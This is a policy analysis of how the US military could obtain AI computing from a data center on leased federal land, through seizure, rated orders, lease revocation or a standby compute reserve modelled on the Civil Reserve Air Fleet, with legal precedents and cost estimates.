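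Closing a data center could cost the government nothing. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to shut down so that their workers and equipment could go to war work. The mine owners sought compensation. The government had not occupied or used the mines, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the order was not a taking. An order to switch off the example site, so that the grid could send 100 megawatts to a munitions plant, would look similar. The lessee would lose the same sales as in a seizure but would probably get no compensation for them, unless the government also took electricity from the lessee's own power plant.

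### The displaced compute customer

The AI developer at the example site might get nothing from the government even if the lessee received full compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate at less than the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire 1918 output of plate and told it not to fill the contract. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the buyer nothing because it had taken the steel but not the contract, and the buyer's loss was only a consequence of that taking.

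A developer that buys accelerator-hours is in much the same position. Suppose it had agreed a price of $2 an hour and the market price is $3 when the government seizes the site. The lost discount over six months is:

219 million hours × ($3 − $2) = $219 million

Under *Omnia*, the developer could not recover this loss from the government. The lessee might gain from the seizure if a court awarded it $3 an hour for time it had already sold at $2 an hour.

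The developer would have a much better claim if it leased the data hall or owned the chips. General Motors was a tenant, and the Court treated its lease as property. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court measured a tenant's loss as the value of using the premises for the rest of the lease, minus the rent the tenant would have owed. If the developer's $2 price was rent under a lease, it could claim the $219 million. But one tenant in *Petty Motor* had no right to recover anything because its lease ended automatically on condemnation. An AI developer should check for such a clause before it signs.

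If the government kept and used the developer's model weights, the developer would have a separate claim. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. But the seizure laws cover land, plants and factories, so probably none of them would let the government take a model.

### What owning the land changes

The government's ownership of the land does not give it authority to seize the private building and chips on top, but it could reduce the price the government must pay for them. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the government condemned part of a ranch that was worth more because the owners had permits to graze cattle on nearby federal land. The government could revoke the permits, and the Supreme Court held that it did not have to pay for the value they added. If the Secretary has kept the power to revoke a data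 center lease at any time, government lawyers could argue that the lessee's right to stay on the land is worth very little. This argument would reduce the price of the chips less, because the lessee could use them elsewhere.

The government could also put a right of temporary possession in the lease. Congress did something similar for private hydropower projects, which need a federal license. Under the U.S. Code, the government can take possession of a licensed project to make munitions or for "any other purpose involving the safety of the United States". It must pay for the use based on a reasonable peacetime profit, restore the property and eventually return it. President Roosevelt used this power in November 1941 to take over a state power project in Oklahoma that was behind schedule, and the government kept it until 1946.

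If a data center lease had a similar clause, the lessee would have agreed to the temporary takeover in advance, and the military would not need to rely on a broad reading of a law about factories. The lease could also set the price. The clause would have to cover the chips explicitly, and if the compute customer owned them, the customer would have to agree too.

### Whether a court would stop a seizure in time

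Truman's seizure began on 8 April 1952. A district judge ordered it to end on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court ruled on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure began. If the government held the example site for that long, it would have:

55 days × 1.2 million accelerator-hours = 66 million accelerator-hours

That is about twice what Meta reported using to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading open model of 2024. The government could therefore finish a large training run before the courts ruled the seizure illegal. A court might act sooner today, since Anthropic won its first order against the Pentagon the same month it sued. But even a few weeks would give the government tens of millions of accelerator-hours.

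A court would be less likely to block a seizure if the government could point to a statute that arguably authorized it. Truman's lawyers had conceded that they were not relying on one. When a statute does authorize a taking, courts normally refuse to block it as long as the owner can sue for compensation afterward. The steel companies could not count on that remedy because earlier decisions had cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unauthorized seizure. That doubt was one of the Court's reasons for ruling at once.

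Congress could also approve a seizure after the fact. Justice Douglas argued in *Youngstown* that only Congress can authorize a seizure, or ratify one the President has already made, because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it. In a war with broad public support, Congress might ratify the seizure before the lessee's case reached the Supreme Court.

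## Standby contracts: the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and a compute reserve

The military could avoid most of the legal uncertainty around seizure by signing a standby contract with the data center company before a war. The Pentagon has had such contracts with airlines since the early 1950s, and since 2021 several groups have proposed a similar reserve for computing. None of these proposals appears to have produced a working reserve. The main difficulty is that airlines have usually had idle planes when the military needed them, while AI companies want every chip they can get.

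### How the air fleet works

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet consists of commercial aircraft that airlines pledge to the military by contract and keep flying for their own customers until the military calls them up. Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* page lists 25 member airlines as of March 2025, including Delta, United, FedEx and several lesser-known cargo carriers. Together they have pledged hundreds of aircraft, according to Federal Times.

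Airlines join voluntarily. In return, the Pentagon favors members when it buys passenger and cargo flights in peacetime. Federal law generally requires the Pentagon to hire members when it charters flights, and 10 U.S.C. 9515 lets it guarantee them a minimum amount of business each year.

In a crisis, the military first asks for volunteers. If volunteers and its own planes cannot meet the need, the head of U.S. Transportation Command can activate the fleet with the Secretary's approval. There are three stages:

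- Stage I covers minor regional crises and disaster relief.
- Stage II covers a major war in one region.
- Stage III covers national mobilization.

Once the military assigns a mission, an airline has 24 to 72 hours, depending on the stage, to have the aircraft and crew ready. The airline's own pilots fly the plane and its mechanics maintain it. Air Mobility Command says the airline keeps operational control and can refuse a mission because of operational risk.

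The airlines earn money from the flights and peacetime business, but get no separate fee for the pledge. Under 10 U.S.C. 9511a, the Secretary of Defense sets a fair and reasonable rate for the flights. Ordinary aviation insurance often excludes war damage, so the Federal Aviation Administration can insure these flights without charging a premium, and the Pentagon covers the agency's losses.

### The three call-ups

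The military first activated the fleet for the Gulf War, from August 1990 to May 1991. Davenport's *US Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve* reports that commercial airlines carried 67% of the troops and 25% of the air cargo to the Gulf, and 85% of the troops and 42% of the cargo on the return. Some airlines worried afterward about gaps in their insurance and customers they had lost to competitors. The government later tied more of its peacetime travel to membership, which suggests it took the risk of losing members seriously.

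The second activation, for the Iraq war, ended in June 2003. Federal Times dates its start to February 2002, but the year must be a mistake for 2003, since the war began that March. Davenport cites an informal survey in which participating airlines were positive about the experience. That is weak evidence of willingness, because the airlines had an interest in keeping the Pentagon's business.

In August 2021 the Pentagon called up 18 aircraft from six airlines to help evacuate people from Afghanistan. These aircraft flew passengers onward from bases outside the country, while military planes made the dangerous flights from Kabul. Commercial airliners made more than 420 flights to support the operation.

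All three call-ups came when airlines had planes to spare. The US economy entered a recession in mid-1990, the attacks of September 2001 had cut demand for air travel, and in 2021 the pandemic was still holding down international flights. There is therefore little evidence of how airlines would respond to a call-up during a boom. The military has also never used stage III, the stage that would cost them most.

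### Ships and satellites

Under a similar arrangement, the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, shipping lines pledge space on their ships and related trucks, trains and port services. The military can call on them in three stages, as it can with the air fleet. A related program pays the owners of 60 US-flagged ships more than $5 million a year per ship to keep them in service and available. The government itself owns the roughly 100 ships of the National Defense Reserve Fleet, which Federal Times treats as the maritime version of the air fleet. A closer equivalent to this government-owned fleet would be a data center the Pentagon built for itself and rarely used.

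A compute reserve could copy the sealift agreement's antitrust protection. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they plan together under a government-approved agreement. Rival cloud companies would want this protection before deciding together whose chips the military should use first.

The Space Force's version, the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve, is much newer. The service was still working out the design with companies in early 2023 and introduced the concept that July. Congress was considering funding in spring 2024, and the Space Force awarded a few small pilot contracts in early 2025. The program has moved slowly even though it had a 70-year-old model to follow.

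Satellite companies raised objections that data center companies could raise too, including that working for the military might make them targets. Craig Miller, who runs Viasat's government business, told Federal Times that a company could "hand over the keys" to part of its network in a crisis, but that the government would have to compensate it fully. He preferred that the military keep capacity "on retainer". A satellite network can move capacity from one customer to another in real time, so the government does not need to take possession of anything.

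Computing resembles satellite bandwidth more than aircraft. A cloud company can reassign accelerators to a new customer remotely, without moving any equipment. The retainer may therefore be a better model for a compute reserve than the air fleet that most of the proposals cite.

### Proposals for a compute reserve

The Trump administration endorsed the general idea in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for formal rules giving the Pentagon priority access to computing during a national emergency. The plan urges the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud providers and other companies, according to MeriTalk. A policy plan cannot itself grant the access, although Defense One (2025) wrote that this one "grants" it.

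A White House science council, the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, a House subcommittee and OpenAI have each made a more detailed proposal. The proposals differ in who would supply the computing and who would control it.

| Proposal | Who commits what | Trigger | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Strategic Computing Reserve, 2021 | Agencies, universities and companies commit computing, data and experts | A program office would write the criteria | Mostly federal agencies | Pilot office, no working reserve |
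| Strategic Compute Reserve, August 2026 | Commercial data centers commit capacity for classified work | War | The Pentagon, presumably, on terms agreed in advance | Think tank proposal |
| Civil Reserve Industrial Base, May 2026 | Commercial facilities commit storage, repair and distribution | The Secretary requires surge support | The Pentagon, partly through peacetime work | In the House subcommittee's text |
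| Strategic compute, May 2026 | The government obtains its own dedicated supply | None, since the supply is always available | The government | Company letter to Congress |

*National Strategic Computing Reserve*, a 2021 blueprint from the National Science and Technology Council, grew out of a consortium that gave COVID-19 researchers free use of supercomputers. The consortium had its basic procedures running within a week in March 2020. It grew to 43 members with more than 600 petaflops of computing, and supported over 100 projects. About 9,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 design, match that peak speed in the high-precision arithmetic scientists use, so less than a fifth of the example site could probably match the whole consortium.

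The blueprint models the reserve on the air fleet and the merchant marine. A program office would recruit providers, negotiate agreements, run at least one exercise a year and write the criteria for activation. A separate federal body would approve each activation. The estimated cost is $2 million a year each for the office and a shared software platform, plus 20% of what an agency spends on computing.

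The 20% would pay for extra machines, which an agency could use for its ordinary work until an emergency. It would then have to give the reserve a much larger share of the whole system. The council's plan would cost little to administer, but 20% more capacity at the example site would mean another 10,000 accelerators. At $30,000 each, they would cost $300 million, not including buildings or power.

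The compute reserve also fits a pandemic better than a war. Researchers would submit project proposals and plan to publish their results, data and code. The council recognized that the reserve would need to handle sensitive work, including defense work, but the consortium had supported only open research.

*National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity" as of December 2024. The tabletop exercise brought together 20 experts, mostly from government agencies, to discuss a gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. Participants saw missing legal authority as a major obstacle, because agencies might own the right computers but lack permission to lend them in a crisis. The organizers left the role of private industry for later. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates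 computing research, lists the Army and the Defense Department among the pilot office's members, but the last activity it lists is a workshop in March 2025.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026) has proposed a compute reserve for wartime. The Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centers in advance, and would secure and certify them in peacetime so that they could switch to classified work. Andreas Theodoropoulos, who presented the proposal in August, cited the war with Iran earlier that year. In the first 38 days of that war, the military's daily use of AI models rose by 4,425%, to a peak of 20 billion tokens (pieces of text, often short words or parts of longer ones).

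The percentage is striking, but the amount of computing is modest:

20 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 231,000 tokens per second

If each accelerator processed only 100 tokens a second, a cautious assumption for a large model serving many users, the peak day would require about 2,300 accelerators, less than 5% of the example site. The military could buy that many outright for about $70 million. A large reserve would be justified only by much heavier use in a war with China, which Theodoropoulos expects, or by the need to train models as well as run them.

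Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major on a fellowship at Georgetown University, focuses on training in a column for The Hill, reposted by QOSHE as *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip* (2026). She argues that the military may need to retrain its models quickly as an enemy adapts, and that access to commercial chips could cut the time from weeks to days. She recommends standby contracts like the Civil Reserve Air Fleet's, and warns that chips stockpiled on bases would sit idle between crises. Her plan would require changing security rules that currently keep classified work out of ordinary commercial data centers.

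Section 322 of the May subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to create a Civil Reserve Industrial Base. Companies would store, repair and distribute spare parts, and regular peacetime work would keep their facilities and staff ready. The section does not mention computing, but it lets the Secretary add "other sustainment-related capabilities". That phrase might cover software that manages spare parts, but using it to call up 50,000 accelerators would strain the wording. Congress could adapt the section to data centers with a short amendment, because it already provides for peacetime work, surge support and security terms.

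OpenAI has asked for a different arrangement. In a letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for chips, data centers, energy and technical staff that are "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". Lehane compared this supply to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve but acknowledged differences. OpenAI would benefit if the government had more capacity to run OpenAI's models.

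Unlike oil, computing time cannot be stored, and this is the most important difference between the two. Chips can be stored, but they lose much of their value within a few years. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute to both oil and steel production capacity. It argues that compute is scarce, concentrated and militarily useful, but does not propose a reserve. Steel capacity is the better guide to designing one, because a government prepares to use steel mills in a war by arranging access to working mills.

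### How well a data center fits the air fleet model

Spare capacity is the weakest part of the analogy. AI companies have consistently wanted to expand their compute faster than chip supply allows, according to a May 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Most large blocks of capacity are also already sold, since buyers often have to sign long-term contracts, as the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* notes. A call-up would therefore take accelerators from someone already using them.

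A war with China could make this worse. IAPS estimates that Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of the most advanced chip manufacturing. If fighting around Taiwan stopped TSMC's shipments, the price of existing accelerators would rise just as the military wanted more of them. Wars have often reduced demand for air travel, but a war with China would probably cut off the supply of new chips without reducing demand for computing.

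The military can replace one cargo plane with another of similar size fairly easily. Accelerators are less interchangeable, because software written for Nvidia's chips may need substantial changes to run on Google's. How interchangeable they are also depends on the type of work. The military could spread requests to a finished model across small amounts of capacity at dozens of sites, so a reserve for running models could accept almost any modern capacity. A large training run needs thousands of accelerators on one fast network, so a reserve for training would have to name specific clusters.

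A cloud company could free accelerators within minutes if the military had already set up and tested its software in the data center, whereas an aircraft has to finish its flight and reach the right airport. A standby contract for computing could therefore require a response in well under the air fleet's 24 hours, at least for unclassified work.

The air fleet works partly because the Pentagon is an important peacetime customer for many of its members, especially the charter and cargo airlines. The Pentagon is much less important to the largest cloud companies. CNAS reported that five technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for its own AI computing is close to $30 billion, about 4% of that amount, and much of it would go to hardware the military would own.

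The Pentagon has also given up some of its bargaining power. The Miami Herald reported AI agreements with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and others this spring. If these companies can win military business without pledging capacity, they have little reason to pledge any. When it renews those deals, the Pentagon could follow the air fleet's example and favor companies that join the reserve. A smaller cloud company would probably respond to this preference more readily than Amazon.

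Before an airline can get a contract, it must hold a Federal Aviation Administration operating certificate and have provided comparable commercial service for a year. Military inspectors then examine its aircraft, training and maintenance, and the Pentagon reviews its safety and finances every six months. Data centers have no equivalent certificate, though the government approves cloud services for sensitive data. Secrecy is a larger problem, because an airline crew can carry soldiers without learning the war plan, but the operator of a computer may be able to see what it processes. Inspectors would have to check the staff, the network and the software that separates customers, and repeat much of that work whenever the operator replaced its chips.

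**Operation.** The lessee would keep using its own staff, as an airline does, so the military would not have to learn an unfamiliar cooling system during a war. Carroll notes, however, that commercial data centers may employ foreign nationals, who could not work around classified systems under current rules. The contract would need to identify enough cleared staff in advance.

The air fleet's right of refusal would also be harder to apply to a compute reserve. An airline can refuse a flight because the route is too dangerous. A company that supplies only accelerators faces no comparable danger from a particular calculation, so it might not need this right. An AI developer that also supplied its model might want to refuse certain uses, as Anthropic did with surveillance and autonomous weapons. A standby contract would let both sides settle those limits in peacetime, when the military still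 has time to choose another developer. According to National Science and Technology Council records, Hewlett Packard Enterprise recommended a stricter rule than the air fleet's, under which providers would have no right to opt out once their resources matched a need.

**Displaced customers.** An airline that loses a plane to a call-up can put passengers on other flights, but in a shortage, the AI developer at the example site might find no replacement capacity at a reasonable price. The COVID-19 consortium caused a milder version of this problem by delaying other scientific projects. A developer can usually save a training run and resume it later, so a few hours' notice would reduce its losses from an interruption.

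The price of that interruption can be estimated. Suppose the lessee pledges 10,000 accelerators for one 90-day call-up. The government pays the normal $3 for each accelerator-hour it uses, but each one costs the displaced developer $15. The uncovered loss is:

10,000 accelerators × 2,160 hours × ($15 − $3) ≈ $259 million

The military has activated the air fleet three times in about 75 years, which works out to a 4% chance in any given year. At that rate, a fair yearly retainer for the example site would be about $10 million, and the lessee could pass most of it on to the developer as a discount. By comparison, buying 10,000 accelerators for $300 million and replacing them every five years would cost $60 million a year, before power and staff.

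If the yearly chance of a call-up is 4%, the standby contract is much cheaper, but it loses that advantage at about 23%. At that point the military would do better to own the chips, which it could also use in peacetime. The military should sign standby contracts while war still looks unlikely, because companies will raise their prices as the danger grows. A volunteer stage would lower the cost further, since some developers have spare capacity at night, when fewer people use their products.

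### Writing the commitment into a lease

A lease on federal land gives the government something to offer besides money. The developer wants the site and its power supply, and the government can require it to join a compute reserve to get them. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes a similar exchange, in which AI companies would accept strong security measures in return for federal help with permits and power. The air fleet has a small precedent in 10 U.S.C. 9513, which lets the Air Force open its airfields to member airlines for commercial use, but only if it keeps the right to shut them out without notice when military needs require it.

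The Army and the lessee sign the lease before the data center has customers, so the lessee can put a clause allowing call-ups into every customer contract from the start. Lenders can also price the commitment before they lend. A claim on 20% of the accelerators for at most 90 days, at a known price, should worry them much less than a power to revoke the whole lease at any time.

A lease is a poor place for the details, however, because it may run for decades while the chips will last perhaps five years. The $500,000 limit on the government's yearly payments under a section 2667 lease would also block a $10 million retainer. If the lessee broke its promise, the landlord's usual remedy would be to end the lease, leaving the military with an empty building.

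The better arrangement is probably a short clause in the lease and a separate standby contract. The clause would require the lessee to join a compute reserve if the Pentagon creates one, to stay in it on reasonable terms, and to bind its customers to the same duty. The last part is essential where the customer owns the chips. The contract would set the amounts, prices and response times, and the two sides would renegotiate it with each generation of hardware. For the example site, it could copy the air fleet's three stages:

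| Stage | Accelerators | Share of the site | Payment for 90 days at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, regional crisis or disaster | 2,500 | 5% | $16 million |
| II, major war | 10,000 | 20% | $65 million |
| III, national mobilization | 25,000 | 50% | $162 million |

If the lessee refused to honor the contract, the government could still send it a rated order under the Defense Production Act, provided Title I was in force.

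The military should include data centers on private land in a compute reserve, along with the leased sites. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet draws on 25 airlines, so the failure of one does not ground the rest. A reserve of only Fort Bliss and Dugway could lose half its members to one grid failure or bankruptcy. Most of the country's accelerators are on private land, and the Pentagon can sign standby contracts with their owners too, though it would have to pay them or offer them other business. The leased sites would be most useful as the first members, where the military could test the contracts and run exercises.

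The Army can still include such a clause in its data center leases, since it does not appear to have signed any yet.

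## Turning a commercial data center to military work in a crisis

To run anything on a data center's accelerators, the military needs not only a legal right to them but also an approved building, a connection to its networks, staff with clearances and a model it may use. At an unprepared site, it would probably need months to start secret work, though unclassified work could start within days. It would need only a small part of the site to run existing models.

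### The conversion steps

The government and the cloud companies publish few times for these steps, so most of the figures below are estimates.

| Step | Time at an unprepared site | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the customer's jobs | Minutes to hours | Commercial cloud practice |
| Copy the customer's data elsewhere | About nine days for 10 petabytes | Estimate |
| Wipe the drives | Hours to a few days | Estimate |
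| Approve the site for secret work | Several months, less if officials accept more risk | Estimate |
| Connect it to a classified network | Weeks to months | Estimate |
| Clear staff for Top Secret work | More than six months | Typical of recent years |
| Replace one AI model with another | More than six months across the Pentagon | Documented in 2026 |

The military can work on several steps at once, so the total would be closer to the longest step than to the sum.

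Cloud companies already stop customers' jobs at short notice. Amazon gives two minutes' warning to customers who rent its cheapest, interruptible capacity. AI developers save their training runs regularly because hardware failures interrupt them. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 accelerators. The AI developer at the example site could therefore stop a training run quickly and lose little work, but it would need longer to find other capacity for its products' users.

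Copying the data out could take much longer. If the developer keeps 10 petabytes on site and has a connection of 100 gigabits per second, the copy takes:

80 million gigabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9 days

A developer with copies of its data elsewhere could skip this step. If the military took only a tenth of the accelerators, the data could stay on the storage that serves the remaining accelerators.

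The lessee mainly has to wipe the drives, because an accelerator's memory loses its contents when the power goes off. If the lessee encrypted the drives, it can wipe them in seconds by destroying the keys. Returning the drives to commercial use after the crisis is harder, because US rules generally call for physically destroying solid-state drives that have held classified data. The military would have to pay for new ones.

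Before a system can handle secret data, a senior official has to accept the remaining security risk by signing an authorization to operate. The defense policy act for fiscal 2026 requires mandatory timelines for the officials who approve cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In a war, an official could accept more risk and sign sooner. The building would be harder to change. A site for Top Secret work needs controlled rooms, alarms and protection against eavesdropping, which a developer building for commercial tenants would have no reason to install.

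A data center on a military base is easier to connect to classified networks. Most large bases already have a link to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret data, so engineers could run a short fiber line from the base's communications building to the data center, with approved encryption devices at each end. A data center on private land would need a new secure circuit from farther away.

Getting cleared staff could take the longest. Interim Secret clearances sometimes come within weeks, but the military would have to find enough people who qualify. It could start by clearing a few dozen people for one data hall and escorting everyone else.

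Title I does not cover employment contracts, so technicians who do not want to work for the military can resign. The lessee would have to offer more money or hire replacements, who would need clearances too.

A running site needs a steady supply of fuel and parts. Diesel generators producing 100 megawatts would burn roughly 170,000 gallons a day, or about twenty tanker trucks. To run for more than a few days, the site would need the grid or a gas pipeline. A parts shortage would take longer to have an effect. If 1% of the accelerators failed each month and nobody could repair them, about 47,000 of the 50,000 would still work after six months. This would only slightly affect running models, but it would seriously disrupt training, because one failed accelerator can stop the whole job. At the rate of interruptions Meta reported, a training run on all 50,000 accelerators would stop about once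 an hour.

### Chips without a model

A government that took over the accelerators might still have no model to run, because the developer can encrypt the model's weights and store the keys elsewhere. The military could install an open model, whose weights anyone can download. But the fiscal 2026 act generally bars the Pentagon from using AI systems from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which rules out some of the strongest open models. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case.

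The military also needs software that connects a model to its own data. It uses Palantir's Maven Smart System for much of its intelligence and targeting work. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the ceiling on the Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. That amount is two-thirds of what the example site's accelerators would cost.

Good models are much less useful without such connections. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who said that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with Anthropic's Claude. The official complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email.

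The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best evidence of how long changing models takes. After Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk on 27 February, the Pentagon gave its offices and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in remarks reported by MeriTalk that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off them by 12 June. On 10 September, 195 days after the designation, Michael told reporters that about 90% had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier.

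These systems already had chips, networks and security approvals, so the military needed the phase-out period just to change models. It would probably switch faster if a model stopped working in the middle of a war, since during the phase-out it could presumably keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. Michael worried about such a failure in a March podcast, asking what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight (Ma, 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). He now wants the Pentagon always to have two or three suppliers. With several models installed, the military would have less need to force any one developer to cooperate.

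### How much computing a war would need

The use of Maven, the US military's AI system, in the 2026 war with Iran is the best public guide to wartime demand. It peaked at 20 billion tokens a day, up 4,425%, and US forces used the system in strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). If the percentage measures the rise to that peak, daily use started at about 440 million tokens.

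Other measures rose much less. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use grew by 89% in a month and unclassified use by 38%. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the number of users had grown fourfold and "daily AI data consumption" eightfold. The figures presumably count different things, and a single peak day exaggerates growth in ordinary use.

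Stanley counted more than 50,000 Maven users, which puts the peak at about 400,000 tokens per user. Breaking Defense puts a heavy individual user of a commercial chatbot at 250,000 tokens a day, so automated work probably produced much of the total.

A measured speed gives a slightly lower estimate than the 2,300 accelerators calculated for the compute reserve. In a test described in NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick*, a server with eight accelerators produced more than 1,000 tokens per second for a single user. At that rate, the peak of 231,000 tokens per second would need:

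231,000 ÷ 1,000 × 8 ≈ 1,850 accelerators

This estimate is about 4% of the example site. The true number could be lower, because a server handling many users at once produces more tokens in total. It could also be higher, because larger models run more slowly, demand varies over the day, and the token count may leave out the models that look for objects in drone video.

A larger war could require much more computing. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, warned that a computing shortfall "could be catastrophic", according to Ma. Stanley wants to extend military AI to over three million users. If each used 400,000 tokens a day, the military would need about 111,000 accelerators at the same rate, or slightly more than two of the example sites would hold. But the military could spread this work over dozens of data centers and take a small share of each.

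Training still needs one large cluster, and Stanley's plan for the Pentagon's own computing reflects this difference. The accelerator counts below are estimates that assume 2 kilowatts per accelerator, as at the example site.

| Planned center | Power | Accelerators | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 100 megawatts or more | 50,000 or more | Training the largest models on classified data |
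| Regional | 10 megawatts or more | 5,000 or more | Adapting models to one region |
| Tactical | Up to 1 megawatt | Up to 500 | Analyzing data near the fighting |

The example site is just large enough to count as a national center. Using every accelerator, it could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 in about 26 days, but training a leading model in 2026 would take much longer.

In a crisis, the military would be more likely to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new data. Running 5,000 accelerators for a week provides 840,000 accelerator-hours, less than 3% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. An order for a tenth of the example site could therefore support a lot of fine-tuning, as long as the military had a model whose developer allowed it.

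### Cloud contracts and government-owned data centers

The military has easier ways to get a few thousand accelerators than taking over a private site. Since December 2022 it has had a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which covers unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work. These companies already run approved data centers with cleared staff. In the first days of a war, the military could buy more capacity there or postpone its own less urgent work.

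If the approved centers don't have enough accelerators for a long war, the military could free some by moving unclassified work to ordinary commercial sites. Plenty of its work might qualify. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the military now also uses Maven for logistics, readiness, supply chain and budget data. The example site would be useful for this kind of work long before it was approved for classified work.

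The Pentagon also wants its own AI data centers. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion request for fiscal 2027, called the AI Arsenal, to build secure data centers at several sites and buy their first accelerators. At $2.5 billion for the building and chips of one example site, the money would pay for about twelve such sites, with about 590,000 accelerators in total. Secure buildings cost more than commercial ones, so the real numbers would be lower.

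According to Stanley, the largest of these centers would stand next to power plants that the military services plan for their bases. Those centers could compete for electricity with leased data centers on the same bases. Stanley says new infrastructure usually takes three to five years and the Pentagon will use industry's existing capacity in the meantime. If construction began in 2027, most of the government's own sites would probably not be ready for a war before 2030.

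Congress may not provide the money. The Pentagon's budget plan relied on $350 billion from a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, and the AI Arsenal was to receive some of it. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports that a $4.2 billion request for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" depended entirely on that bill. This request may be part of the $29.5 billion.

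The bill has been in trouble since at least June, when *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reported that the senior Republican appropriators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins doubted it would pass. Republicans had lost hope in it by 19 November (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He thought a much smaller bill might still cover the costs of operations in Venezuela and Iran (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

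The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* preserves nearly $69 billion of the money by moving it into the regular spending bill, including large sums for missile defense and fighter jets. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* prioritizes munitions, drones, ships and other weapons, so the AI Arsenal may get much less than $29.5 billion. If so, the Pentagon would depend more on private data centers and have more reason to use its claims on the leased ones.

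### One crisis at the example site

Suppose a war begins in the western Pacific while Title I is in force. If the Air Force has made no preparations, it sends the lessee a rated order for 5,000 accelerators. If it has a standby contract and a tested, approved data hall, it uses the second stage of the contract sketched for the example site to call up 10,000 accelerators for 90 days. The table shows the estimated accelerator-hours available to the military by three dates.

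| Time since the war began | Rated order, unprepared site | Standby contract, prepared site |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0 | Up to 240,000 |
| One month | 1.1 million | 7.2 million |
| Six months | 19.3 million | 21.6 million |

**After one day**, the Air Force would probably have no capacity under the rated order, because the lessee would normally have 15 working days to answer. A willing lessee could still offer some capacity for unclassified work the same day. Under the standby contract, the lessee would pause the AI developer's jobs in the prepared hall, and secret work could start within hours.

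After one month, the Air Force would have had its 5,000 accelerators for about nine days if the lessee had accepted the order at the deadline and started work at once. It would probably still be waiting for approval to run secret work on them.

Seizure could provide far more computing in the same month. If the lessee's staff stayed and the government had its own software running after a week, all 50,000 accelerators would produce 27.6 million accelerator-hours by day 30, not much less than Meta needed to train Llama 3.1. A court might end the seizure in that time, and the AI developer would have no reason to help. If the government had revoked the lease instead, the lessee would still need about a week after day 30 to finish removing its racks.

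After six months, the rated order would have supplied nearly as many accelerator-hours as the standby contract, which expired after 90 days. If the Air Force still needed the accelerators when the contract expired, it would have to negotiate an extension or issue a rated order. But the two totals are not equally useful. If the unprepared site received approval for secret work on day 120, only 7.4 million of its 19.3 million accelerator-hours could go to secret work. The standby contract's main advantages are therefore speed and secrecy, and it would matter less in a war that lasted years.

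The next table compares all five claims at the example site. The times and amounts are estimates.

| Claim | What it delivers | How soon it provides computing | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Land, perhaps the building and power plant, but no chips | Six months or more, once the military has bought chips | Nobody, if the lease keeps the power |
| In-kind rent | About 114 accelerators for $3 million in rent | The same day, if the military already uses them | Nobody, unless the lessee breaches the lease |
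| Rated order | 5,000 accelerators, ahead of other customers | About three weeks, but months for secret work | The lessee on limited grounds; staff can resign |
| Seizure | The whole site, without the developer's model | About a week, but months for secret work | A court can stop it; staff can resign |
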